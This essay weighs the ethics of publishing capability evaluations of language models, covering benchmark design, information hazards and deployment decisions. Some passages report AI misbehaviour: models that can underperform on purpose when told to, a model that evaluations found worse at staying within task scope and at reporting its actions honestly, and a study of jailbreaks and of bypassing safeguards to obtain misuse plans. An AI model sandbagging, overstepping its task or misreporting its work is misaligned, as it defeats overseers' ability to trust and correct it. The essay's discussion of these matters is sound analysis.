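# The Ethics of Publishing Capability Evaluations of Large Language Models

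## What a capability evaluation reveals, and to whom

A capability evaluation tests the abilities of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Testers give the model a set of tasks, mark its answers and report the result, usually as a score. Developers test their models before release, and universities, companies and government institutes also run tests. Anyone can read a published result, including people who want to do harm.

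A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, which may differ from what it does in use. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international research agenda, separates a model's capabilities from its propensities, meaning what it tends to do with them. Most commercial models also have safeguards, such as trained refusals and filters, that block some of the answers the model could otherwise give. A model that refuses every question about poisons may still be able to answer them.

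### How testers build one

Testers first need items, which are individual questions or tasks. A fixed set of items with a scoring method is a benchmark. In *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) built a 149-item benchmark at Benchling, a software platform for laboratory biology. They started from 96 published protocols, which are step-by-step instructions for experiments. They compared each protocol with a version that a working scientist had altered for a new purpose, and turned the differences into questions. At least two scientists with doctorates reviewed every item.

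OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes another approach, a test called TroubleshootingBench. (A system card, or model report, is the document a developer publishes with a model.) Biologists wrote out 52 protocols they had used themselves and devised three troubleshooting questions for each. The procedures are not available online, which guards against contamination, where test items in a model's training data raise its score without making it more capable.

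Elicitation comes next. It is the use of prompts, tools and training to draw out a model's full ability. Sivakumar and colleagues ran nine models at their highest reasoning effort, gave them internet search and took ten attempts at every item. In an August 2026 update on its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI likewise reported using maximum effort for capability tests, to find the upper bound. For safety tests it used the lowest setting, which is closer to what most users get. These choices can change a ranking. In the Benchling test, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol were statistically level on a single attempt, but Kimi K3 was clearly ahead when the team kept the best of ten.

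Scoring open-ended answers takes a marking scheme. In the Benchling test another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 on every criterion *i* in the scheme, and each criterion carried a weight *w* for its importance. The score is the share of the available points that the answer earned:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{2\sum_i w_i}$$

Under a scheme with weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that earns full credit on the first criterion, partial credit on the second and none on the third gets 13 points out of 20, or 65%. Claude Opus 5 averaged 59.2% over all items and attempts, and the other eight models averaged between 34.1% and 47.1%.

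Small scoring decisions affect such numbers. Sivakumar and colleagues counted a refusal as zero. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risk, leaves refused answers out of its scores to measure how well the model does when it answers. Answer length also affects scores, because longer answers have more chances to satisfy a marking scheme. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the Sol model earned 64.1 points on a test of help for clinicians, and 60.5 after a correction for long answers.

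A model's score means little without human scores on the same test. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives that model a score of about 61% on a set of virology problems, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. For OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), 19 scientists with doctorates answered questions about faulty protocols. Their median score was 42%, and their consensus answers scored 54%. Sivakumar and colleagues did not test people, so nobody can say whether 59.2% is better or worse than a working biologist's score. Human baselines also go out of date as models improve. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, OpenAI gives the experts' score as 70%; GPT-4 scored 39% in 2023, and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later.

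### Ordinary work and dangerous abilities

Many evaluations concern ordinary work such as medical advice, coding, and office tasks. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduced a set of 100 routine laboratory tasks. Buyers use results like these to choose a product, and developers advertise them.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping with biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes several designs in its *Issue Brief* on types of safety evaluation. A "maximal capability" test examines the model before its developer adds safeguards, and a safeguard test examines it afterwards. An uplift study compares how far people get with the model and how far others get with only ordinary resources such as web search. SecureBio's 61% figure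 came from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its biological filters switched off, so it does not measure the help an ordinary user would receive.

The two families of evaluation can cover the same subject matter. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is a model for biological research that OpenAI offers only to vetted organisations. Under the heading of beneficial capabilities, OpenAI reported that the model scored 63.2% on a test of linking changes in real laboratory protocols to their outcomes, compared with 55.8% for the general model OpenAI developed it from. OpenAI reported two more tests of protocol troubleshooting under the heading of severe risks. It treats the first result as a measure of the product's usefulness and compares the others with thresholds for severe harm. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) keeps the same division.

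This property is called dual use, meaning that the same knowledge or tool serves both beneficial and harmful ends. It is common well outside biology. In a single paragraph, the launch page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists software engineering and professional work among the model's strengths and reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws.

Misuse is the deliberate use of a model or a finding to cause harm, but outsiders often cannot establish intent. In September 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, the developer Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". That wording does not state what the scientists intended.

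### One test, six parts, four readers

Suppose a university group builds a test of how well models troubleshoot laboratory protocols. Each of its 200 items gives a protocol, describes a failed result and asks what went wrong. In a typical item, a student tries to copy a stretch of DNA and ends up with nothing because one step ran too hot. Most of the items (180) cover everyday methods, and the other 20 cover growing viruses. The group tests four models. The best answers 62% of the items correctly, and an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, answers 51%. The median score for biologists with doctorates is 44%. The group and its figures are fictional, but the test's design resembles that of OpenAI's tests.

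The group could publish its aggregate score, the names of the models, the items with their answers, the transcripts (the full record of what each model received and wrote), the elicitation method, and its interpretation of the results. It can release any of these without the rest. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on reporting divides the information from biological evaluations into 18 kinds and sorts them by how widely to share each.

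This section compares four readers of a capability evaluation: a hospital that wants an assistant for its diagnostic laboratory, a regulator, a rival developer, and someone who wants to make a biological weapon.

| Published part | The hospital learns | The regulator learns | The rival learns | The malicious reader learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate score | whether a trial is worth the money | whether models now outdo trained biologists | what mark to beat | that a model could help at the bench |
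| Names of the models | which product to try | which company to question | who is ahead | which model to use |
| Items and answers | whether the test resembles its own work | whether the test is sound | what to practise on | how to fix 200 faulty protocols |
| Transcripts | what a wrong answer looks like | whether the marking was fair | how a competitor's model reasons | the model's advice, ready to copy |
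| Elicitation method | how much set-up the score required | whether the testers tried hard enough | techniques to adopt | how to get the same performance |
| Interpretation | what the testers would rely on | how serious they think the risk is | which weaknesses to fix | which abilities worry experts |

Scores become more useful, to both well-meaning and malicious readers, when they are published with the names of the models tested. A hospital that wants to buy a model has little use for a score if it doesn't know which model earned it. But the names can also show a malicious reader that a downloadable model outscores the median biologist, and its developer cannot recall or centrally fix copies that have already been downloaded. The Frontier Model Forum generally favours naming the models tested, but it warns against drawing attention to one that is good at producing harmful information and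 has poor safeguards.

The risk of publishing the test items depends almost entirely on their content. Students can find a working method for copying DNA in a textbook, so most of the 180 everyday answers give an attacker nothing new. But a corrected step in growing a virus might save an attacker weeks of failed attempts. Publication also makes the test less reliable over time, because developers who gather training data from the web will collect the answers too.

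Specialists disagree about whether to publish the elicitation method. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. The Frontier Model Forum would keep the details within trusted networks, though it reports that many experts want them public. Regulators have a strong interest in seeing the method, because a low score is reassuring only if the testers made a serious effort, and outsiders can't judge that without knowing the method.

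### Hazards in true information

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for such risks is "information hazard", which *Information Hazards* (2011) defines as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom distinguished several forms by what is passed on. Specific data can be hazardous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A general idea can also be hazardous, even without details. A well-prepared team may need no guidance beyond the idea of using fission to make a bomb. A demonstration that something is possible can also encourage others to try it.

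In the protocol test, the answers about viruses come closest to hazardous data. The score alone is more like a hazardous idea, because it shows that a model can do this kind of work.

An attention hazard, which is harder to see, arises when someone points people towards a harmful possibility, even if every fact involved is already public. Bostrom reasons that an adversary has to search countless ways of doing harm to find a good one. A list of the abilities that most alarm experts shortens that search, and the better the experts are at finding weak points, the more useful their list is to an adversary. Concealment can also draw attention, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the hidden information is valuable. Bostrom was compiling a catalogue and did not try to establish how common or serious such harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of openness.

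OpenAI had to make such a judgement in November 2026. Before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, it asked two experts in pandemic science to elicit ideas for biological threats from a version without safeguards. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reproduces the passage of the system card in which OpenAI reported the experts' overall verdict that the model was weak at inventing such threats. OpenAI withheld the specific findings, saying they could draw attention to harmful biological insights. Readers therefore have the model's name and a short interpretation, and the details stayed with the testing group.

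### Harm without a villain

A finding can also do damage when a well-meaning reader trusts the score too much. Suppose the hospital's laboratory manager sees 62% for the model and 44% for the biologists, and lets the assistant change diagnostic protocols unsupervised. Each test item contained one fault that the testers had planted and described, but in the hospital nobody announces that a fault exists. Sivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their own benchmark does not directly measure whether models improve results at the bench. If the assistant gets a change wrong, a patient may receive a false test result even though the score was accurate.

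The risk of misuse is a reason to publish less, but readers who might overrate a score need more detail, such as sample items, examples of failure, and the test conditions. If the university group cuts its paper down to the aggregate score, it keeps the 20 virus items private and leaves the hospital with the number that is easiest to misread.

The decision to publish an evaluation depends on whether the results help people deploy a model responsibly, by making better decisions about where and how to use it, and on whether publishing them carries a risk of misuse. The first question doesn't settle the second, because a developer can run a test and act on the results without publishing them.

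## Does evaluation make deployment more responsible?

The argument that publishing evaluations makes deployment more responsible has four premises:

1. People who deploy models act on beliefs about what the models can do.
2. Without measurement, these beliefs err in both directions: people expect too much of a model at some tasks and too little at others.
3. Evaluation corrects the beliefs.
4. Publication brings the correction to the people who decide.

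Deployment here means releasing a model or using it, so the people who decide whether to deploy a model include the developer, the hospital that buys an assistant, and the patient who asks a chatbot about a headache.

A developer who accepts the first three premises should test its model before release and act on the results, but only the premise about publication gives it a reason to share them. That premise depends on the fact that a developer decides whether to release a model but many other people decide what to use it for. If developers made every decision that mattered, private testing would be enough.

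### What people believe without a test

That people act on their beliefs about a model hardly needs defending, although price and competition also shape decisions and sometimes settle them before anyone has run a test. The claim that untested beliefs err in both directions needs evidence, and some comes from a comparison of what people and models find hard. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote simple questions that at least one leading model had got wrong, and gave them to people as well as to models. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always solved. The models did badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. Across 19 kinds of question, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64, so the kinds that people found easier tended to be the ones that models found harder. Anyone who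 assumes that a model struggles where a person would struggle will underrate it at logic and overrate it at counting. (The people answered a larger set of questions than the models did, so the comparison holds for the order of the categories and not for the absolute scores.)

Trying a model out does not reliably show whether its answers are accurate. In one experiment in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated the answers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions of the kind patients ask. The physicians' ratings differed clearly between the three models on accuracy, urgency and potential harm, while the laypeople rated all three favourably, with little difference between them. Fifteen raters are too few to settle much, but the result is unsurprising, because readers without medical training can tell whether an answer is clear but have little means of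 telling whether it is right. Laypeople also tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them as more accurate and complete.

Casual use can also make a model look weaker than it is. The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 advanced models since 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares models in a minimal set-up with models that outside developers had equipped with better tools and instructions. On a software engineering benchmark, the better set-up raised the average success rate by almost 40% in late 2024. A manager who had tried only the minimal set-up would have underestimated the finished product.

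### Models alone, and models with people

Whether an evaluation corrects such beliefs depends on what it measures. The clearest demonstration is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised study of medical self-assessment. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios of illness at home and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The team recruited 1,298 people in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) to work out what was wrong and what to do. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web search. Each group gave 600 responses.

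The team also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and ran a version in which another language model played the patient.

| Who worked through the scenario | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Model with a simulated patient | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Model with a real person | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they did worse at naming a relevant condition, with the control group's odds of naming one 1.76 times higher.

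Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts closely, and in 16 of them the person's first message left out information the model needed. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but people often failed to include it in their final answer. On average a model suggested 2.21 conditions, of which 34% were right. Of the conditions people then listed, 38.7% were right, so they had barely managed to pick out the good suggestions. Small differences in wording could also change the model's advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar terms, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

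Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions as the scenarios they gave to users. The models mostly passed, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right. A hospital therefore couldn't predict how well users would do by subtracting a fixed amount from a model's exam score. Simulated patients were also a poor guide, because their success at naming conditions was unrelated to that of real people.

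These figures describe models from 2024 and should not be quoted as the performance of current chatbots. Newer models score higher on medical tests, but Bean and colleagues leave open whether those gains reach real users. Some evidence suggests that the difficulty persists in newer products. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, and found that in more than half of true emergencies it recommended a check-up within a day or two instead of a visit to an emergency department. When the scenario included family or friends who played down the symptoms, its advice in borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), which cites both studies, traces the problem to the step of forming a usable question. Doctors do this by taking a history, but a test that gives the model a tidy description of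 the case has already done it.

People do sometimes benefit from a model's capabilities. The AI Security Institute asked people without a scientific background to write laboratory protocols for recovering viruses. Those who used advanced models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, compared with a group that had only the internet. Bean and colleagues made the same kind of comparison and found the opposite result, but the institute's task was one where success would worry a government. Together, the two findings rule out a general rule for predicting how users will perform from a model's own score, so evaluators have to test the model with people.

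Exam results had encouraged the belief that chatbots were ready to advise patients. The medical study, itself an evaluation but a better-designed one, corrected that belief. This supports a narrower version of the premise that evaluation corrects beliefs, in which the evaluation must be well designed.

### Sixteen right answers in a row

Even a test that closely resembles the intended use can report success in a misleading way. Most benchmarks measure how often a model is right on a single attempt. A laboratory that runs the same check every morning also needs to know whether the model will be right every time.

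Kelly and colleagues, who work at Google, designed *Humanity's First Exam* to measure this. It has 544 short questions, arranged in 136 families. Each family contains four versions of one task, with different names, wording or pictures and the same underlying logic. The team put every question to each model six times and calculated two scores. The ordinary score is the share of single attempts that were right. The strict score estimates the chance that a model would succeed on four attempts at each of the four versions, which makes sixteen successes in a row. If *c* is the number of correct answers out of six on version *j*, the strict score for a family is

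$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

Suppose a model attempts each of four versions six times and gets one answer wrong, on the fourth version. It has 23 right answers out of 24, or 96%. Its strict score for the family is 1 × 1 × 1 × 5/15, or 33%, because only 5 of the 15 ways to draw four of the six attempts at the fourth version exclude the wrong answer.

The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on the ordinary measure. Their strict scores averaged 86%, from 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra down to 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Differences that look negligible on one measure are large on the other: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single attempts and by 29.4 points on the strict score. (Refusals to answer harmless questions account for 4.4 points of that gap.)

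Across the 18 models in the study, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions it got wrong only sometimes. A buyer who tries each task once will find the consistent failures but will often miss the occasional ones until the model is in use.

The kind of task also matters. Errors in reading pictures made up 73% of the wrong answers. The nine best models had strict scores of 83% to 97% on families of text-only questions and 64% to 89% on families with images. A hospital that plans to have a model read photographs of test strips should look at the scores for questions with images.

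Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so 86% is not an estimate of how reliable models are at everyday work. The margins of error are also wide. The second-ranked model's strict score was 86.9%, give or take 5.2 points, and the fifth-ranked model's was 80.5%, give or take 6.4, so their order could easily be different. Human volunteers got 90.8% of the original questions right, but none of them answered the same question more than once, so the results don't show that people are steadier than models.

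A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. The AI Security Institute found that some models could deliberately underperform when told to, but by late 2025 it had no evidence that any had done so unprompted.

### Who needs to hear the result

Evaluations have changed deployment decisions in documented cases, the best of which date from 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI evaluated its coming model GPT-6 Astra internally in August and could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. Under the company's safety framework, a model at that level could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI slowed the release, expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. It later confirmed the rating. Axios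 reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI released the model in September to a limited set of organisations first and kept the strongest cyber abilities for a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it had flagged as potentially high risk.

In this case, a capability evaluation changed the timing of a release, who had access, and the product itself. Few such cases are publicly known. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes this as possibly the first time a leading developer openly slowed a model because of cyber concerns.

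In a second case, OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that OpenAI's safety head, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two internal evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the authorised scope of a task and one of whether it honestly reported what it had done. Kanchwala writes that OpenAI cancelled the release, while the Associated Press story carried in KSBY News' *OpenAI's new AI tool was too capable* (2026) describes a slower rollout. Both evaluations measured what the model tended to do rather than what it could do, so the case supports testing in general more than capability evaluation.

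Other developers have held models back without publicly tying the decision to a particular result. Google initially kept Gemini 4 Argon from the general public, according to *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (Digital Journal, 2026). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (CyberScoop, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed a release to give researchers time to develop new protections. These decisions may well have rested on evaluations, but a general concern about safety is weaker evidence of that than a named finding. Even the Astra case warrants some scepticism, because the account of OpenAI's reasons comes from OpenAI, and developers also advertise their models when they call them dangerously capable.

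In both OpenAI cases, the company ran the tests itself and acted before the public saw any results. These cases are good evidence that evaluation can make deployment more responsible, but they provide no evidence that publishing the results does.

The AI Security Institute's history also shows that testing models can be separated from publishing the results. For its first two years, the institute shared its results mainly with government and AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It then decided to publish because it thought the public needed accessible evidence to navigate rapid change. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) gives similar reasons: transparency, public understanding and a better-informed debate. It adds that the institute's work "helps companies make risk-aware deployment decisions", but it describes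 that help as coming through day-to-day contact with the companies, which would continue if the institute published nothing. The government also wants to build trust and highlight the institute's technical work. These are ordinary aims for a public body, but they provide little evidence that anyone deploys a model more carefully.

The design of the *Frontier AI Trends Report* fits these purposes. It gives combined results, such as a rise in success at apprentice-level cyber tasks from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% in 2025. The AI Security Institute did not set out to compare particular models or developers, warns readers not to treat the trends as a forecast, and withholds the details of its high-risk tasks. Such a report can help a minister decide how much to spend on cyber defence, but it will not help a hospital choose between two products. By spring 2026 the institute was also publishing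 evaluations of named models, including one of GPT-5.5's cyber capabilities. These evaluations come closer to what a buyer needs.

Private sharing works when the decision-makers are few and the tester knows who they are. A government institute can contact the handful of companies that build the most advanced models, but not every hospital, school and small business that might buy one, let alone every patient. Most of them also lack the means to test a model themselves; few hospitals could recruit 1,298 volunteers. Publication is the practical way to reach so many unknown decision-makers. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, makes the broader claim that sharing information about capabilities lowers the overall risk from AI. Publication's wider reach is a good reason to expect it to help, but this remains an inference. There is much less evidence that published results change what buyers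 do than that private results change what developers do.

### When the argument holds

We can calculate what a published result must be like to improve a decision. Suppose the hospital from the protocol example is deciding whether to let a model change diagnostic protocols unsupervised, and it thinks there is a 60% chance that the model is reliable enough. Unsupervised use would be worth 100 points if the model is reliable and −300 if it is not, while carrying on as before is worth 0. (All the figures are invented.) Deploying the model without a test is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 300 = −60 points on average, so the hospital should wait.

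Now someone publishes a test. Every reliable model passes it, and so does a share *q* of the unreliable ones. If the hospital deploys the model whenever it passes, the average value is

$$V = 0.6 \times 100 - 0.4 \times q \times 300 = 60 - 120q$$

With a perfect test, *q* is 0 and the hospital gains 60 points from reading the paper. If half of the unreliable models pass, it gains nothing. If three-quarters pass, it loses 30 points.

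The first condition, which follows from what determines *q*, is that the test has to resemble how the model will be used, including the people who will work with it. A test passes many unreliable models when it leaves out whatever makes them fail in use. For example, medical exam questions leave out patients who forget to mention a symptom, and the university group's protocol test leaves out ordinary days when nobody says anything is wrong.

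The paper must also state the error, because the damage occurs when a reader assumes *q* is near 0 for lack of any reason to think otherwise. A hospital that knows *q* is three-quarters will ignore the pass and carry on as before, so the test is useless to it but harmless. In practice the statement should cover more than statistical uncertainty. Kelly and colleagues give margins of error for every model and also report how often models fail on repeated attempts, by type of task. A reader could not work out the 86% from the 96% to 98% alone.

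Finally, the result must be able to change the decision. If the hospital has already signed the contract and will deploy the model whatever its score, the average value is −60 with or without the test. The same holds for a developer whose launch date is fixed. One safeguard is to commit in advance to a response to each result. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), at least 12 companies had by November 2025 published frameworks that set out tests and the protective measures they intended to take as their models became more capable. OpenAI's "critical" level for cyber capabilities comes from such a framework, and GPT-6 Astra's rating did have consequences. But a framework is a statement of intent, and only an inconvenient result tests whether the company will follow it.

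### When a good score permits too much

Critics of publication can use the same calculation to argue that published scores make buyers more willing to deploy a model. A manager who would have hesitated to let a chatbot advise patients can now point to a paper in which it scored 95%, and so can the company selling it. The worse the test, the more often unreliable models pass it, and because a published number seems authoritative, people are less likely to ask how it was produced. On this view, the university group would do less harm by not publishing its 62% score.

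One reply is that withholding test results does not make people who already trust chatbots more cautious. Surveys cited by Bean and colleagues found that one in six American adults already consulted a chatbot about health at least once a month. These people rely on lay impressions, which are favourable whether or not the answers are good. One participant in the medical study explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

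This reply holds for chatbots that the public already uses, but not for institutions that usually wait for evidence before using a model, which include much of medicine. In the calculation, three-quarters of unreliable models pass the poor test. Someone who would otherwise have used the model regardless, with an average outcome of −60, improves that average to −30 by following the test, because it screens out some bad models. A hospital that would otherwise have waited, with an outcome of 0, does worse by following the same test, because its average outcome falls to −30.

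For those institutions, the remedy is for evaluators to state which uses a score does not support. A benchmark of three models on respiratory questions, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, does this well. GPT-5.5 gave the highest share of clinically acceptable answers, a result that a vendor could easily advertise. But the paper also concludes that all three models made major safety errors, especially in acute cases. It limits its findings to the prompts and versions tested and rules out leaving emergency triage or medication changes to the models alone. A manager can still ignore this warning but cannot cite the paper as approval. The university group could do the same by stating that its 62% result does not support letting a model change diagnostic protocols unsupervised.

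## How published findings could help someone cause harm

An evaluation paper can be accurate and carefully worded and still help someone who wants to do harm. How much it helps depends on whether attackers would have acquired the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it, two factors that *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) identifies for AI research in general. A state weapons laboratory may already know everything in a paper, while a teenager with no training may be unable to use any of it. Publication most helps the people in between, who can apply a finding but could not have made it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone".

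Different parts of a publication can help different people cause harm. In the university group's protocol test, for example, a corrected step for growing a virus is useless to someone without a laboratory, but anyone who can download a file can act on the name of the best open-weight model.

Researchers have not traditionally regarded evaluation as especially risky. In a survey for *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023), specialists in language technology rated how vulnerable their own tasks were to misuse, on a scale from 1 to 5. Work on datasets and evaluation averaged 3.1, compared with 4.3 for applications. The survey was small and predates ChatGPT, with 48 complete responses from spring 2022. The harms respondents linked to evaluation were surveillance, manipulation and "ethics washing", none of which involves a weapon.

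A published evaluation could help an attacker in four main ways. Its test items may contain hazardous knowledge, its results may show which model to use, its conclusions may draw attention to a danger, and the benchmark may serve as a training target.

### Test items that contain hazardous knowledge

A malicious reader with the answers to the 20 virus questions in the protocol test learns how to fix each failed procedure without using a model.

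The features that make a test good also make its answers more valuable to an attacker. For example, OpenAI chose the procedures in TroubleshootingBench because they were not online, so publishing the test would put them there. Expert review makes the answers more valuable still, because it removes errors that someone relying on internet forums would have to discover in the laboratory. Publishing a multiple-choice quiz on textbook facts carries much less risk.

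Knowing the answer is not enough to carry out an attack. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, treats hazardous knowledge as one of three stages through which a model could help someone cause harm, and it does not cover physical execution. Someone who has read all 20 virus items still needs materials, equipment, laboratory practice and a way to avoid detection.

The time it takes to learn the same thing independently varies by item, from a few minutes with a textbook to weeks of lab work. An attacker could also ask a model, but the best model in the protocol test got 38% of the items wrong, and without the published answer key, someone who needs the answer usually can't tell which ones.

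### Rankings of models

An attacker can use a table of results to find the best model for a harmful task. Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) warn in *Debatable Intelligence* that people could use their findings to identify models that excel at persuasive writing. They tested how closely 23 models' ratings of 631 debate speeches matched human ratings, with 15 people rating each speech. They then had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches. Five of the best model judges rated these above speeches by expert human debaters.

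The warning applies more to this kind of research than to this study. The study compared 23 models as judges, but GPT-4.1 was the only current model that wrote speeches, so a propagandist cannot use the results to choose which model to write with. No person rated the new speeches, and Sternlicht and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may have rewarded tidy structure. The judges also scored how good each text was as an opening speech, not how well it would change a voter's mind or defraud a pensioner. An attacker could learn about as much by asking several chatbots for a speech and reading the results.

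Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, come closer to publishing a list of targets. As part of a study of debates between copies of the same model, they measured how easily models change their answers under pressure. They challenged models' answers to multiple-choice questions with counterarguments of four strengths, with and without a claim that other participants agreed. Without that claim, the share of challenges that made a model abandon a correct answer ranged from 5% to 76% across 15 models. Li and colleagues warn that readers could misread such scores as a leaderboard of the models easiest to mislead. They discourage citing the figures alone, because a model that never changes its answers also won't correct its mistakes.

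A fraudster could use the scores to choose which company's automated assistant to attack, but would still need to know how the company had set up the assistant, what it was allowed to do and where staff checked its decisions. The ranking is easy to reproduce. The smallest version of the test needs 1,800 answers per model, which a short program can collect, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a determined adversary could rebuild the challenges.

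Other rankings concern safeguards. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight open-weight models against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.1% for plain requests to 18.7% under attack. That average is of little use to an attacker, but a table of each model's results for each kind of hazard would help an attacker choose which model to use. Maple and colleagues published an overall result for each model and, separately, a result for each kind of hazard across all the models. They withheld the results for each model on each kind of hazard, partly because they could not yet give proper margins of error for them. They also kept the attacks private.

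For open-weight models, a ranking of safeguards may matter less than it seems, because people can remove the safeguards. OECD's *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* (2026), an automatically generated summary in a public incident database, describes research by the security companies SentinelOne and Censys. The companies found criminals using open models without safety features for scams, phishing and disinformation. These criminals don't need a list of models that refuse less often. The list is more useful to someone who lacks the skill to alter a model, or who wants a more capable model that runs only on its developer's servers. The developer of a model that runs only on its own servers can respond by fixing the weakness.

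### Reports that draw attention to a danger

A report can also create an attention hazard. If a developer writes that its model gave worrying help at a particular stage of producing a pathogen, the reader learns which stage to ask about but still lacks the instructions and everything needed to follow them.

Pointing out a danger does not help attackers if the danger is already obvious. Nobody needs a paper to discover that a chatbot can write a scam email. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that warning defenders is redundant when a technology can be misused in a single, obvious way, and valuable when it has many hidden weaknesses. The same reasoning applies to attackers, so an attention hazard is greatest in fields where weak points would take a long time to find.

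Even advocates of fuller reporting accept that published findings could help someone cause harm. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers for enough detail to let outsiders judge a test, but it marks several of its criteria as especially likely to create information or attention hazards. For these it recommends attestation, in which an independent party states that it has seen and checked details withheld from the public. It adds that the unmarked criteria could also create hazards.

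### What three models made of 51 papers

An expert who points out weak points gives an attacker less help if a model can find the same ones. In *Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts by Using Large Language Models*, Hashemi, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could find harmful uses for published research. They picked 51 recent papers on language technology that looked open to misuse, from areas such as text generation, information retrieval, and bias and fairness. GPT-4.1, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote one plan per paper for misusing its data, methods or tools, producing 153 plans in total. The models did this only after the team bypassed their safeguards.

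One of the source papers was itself an evaluation paper. It presented a tool for measuring bias in language models so that developers could make them fairer, and GPT-4.1 turned it into a plan for covert manipulation.

The three models then marked all the plans from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, feasibility and technical soundness. These are the average overall marks:

| Judge | Plans by GPT-4.1 | Plans by Grok-3 | Plans by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
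|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4.39 | 4.39 | 4.48 |
| Grok-3 | 3.96 | 4.09 | 4.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.65 | 3.54 | 3.79 |

The marks depended far more on the judge than on the author of the plan. The judges agreed most closely on how harmful the plans were and differed more on whether they were feasible and sound, which is the more important question. In one case GPT-4.1 recorded that a plan named its dataset when it did not, an error the other two judges caught. General leniency explains GPT-4.1's marks better than the bias towards its own work that Hashemi and colleagues suggest, because it gave its highest average to Gemini's plans.

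Hashemi and colleagues conclude that assessing such risks requires human judges, which their study didn't have. Nobody carried out any of the plans, and the models made up the expected results. Because the team chose papers that looked easy to misuse, the study can't show how common such papers are.

It is unclear how much the source papers contributed. In a pilot, models wrote a harmful plan in response to a question the researchers had supplied themselves, so an attacker may not need a source paper. If so, withholding a paper would prevent little of this kind of misuse.

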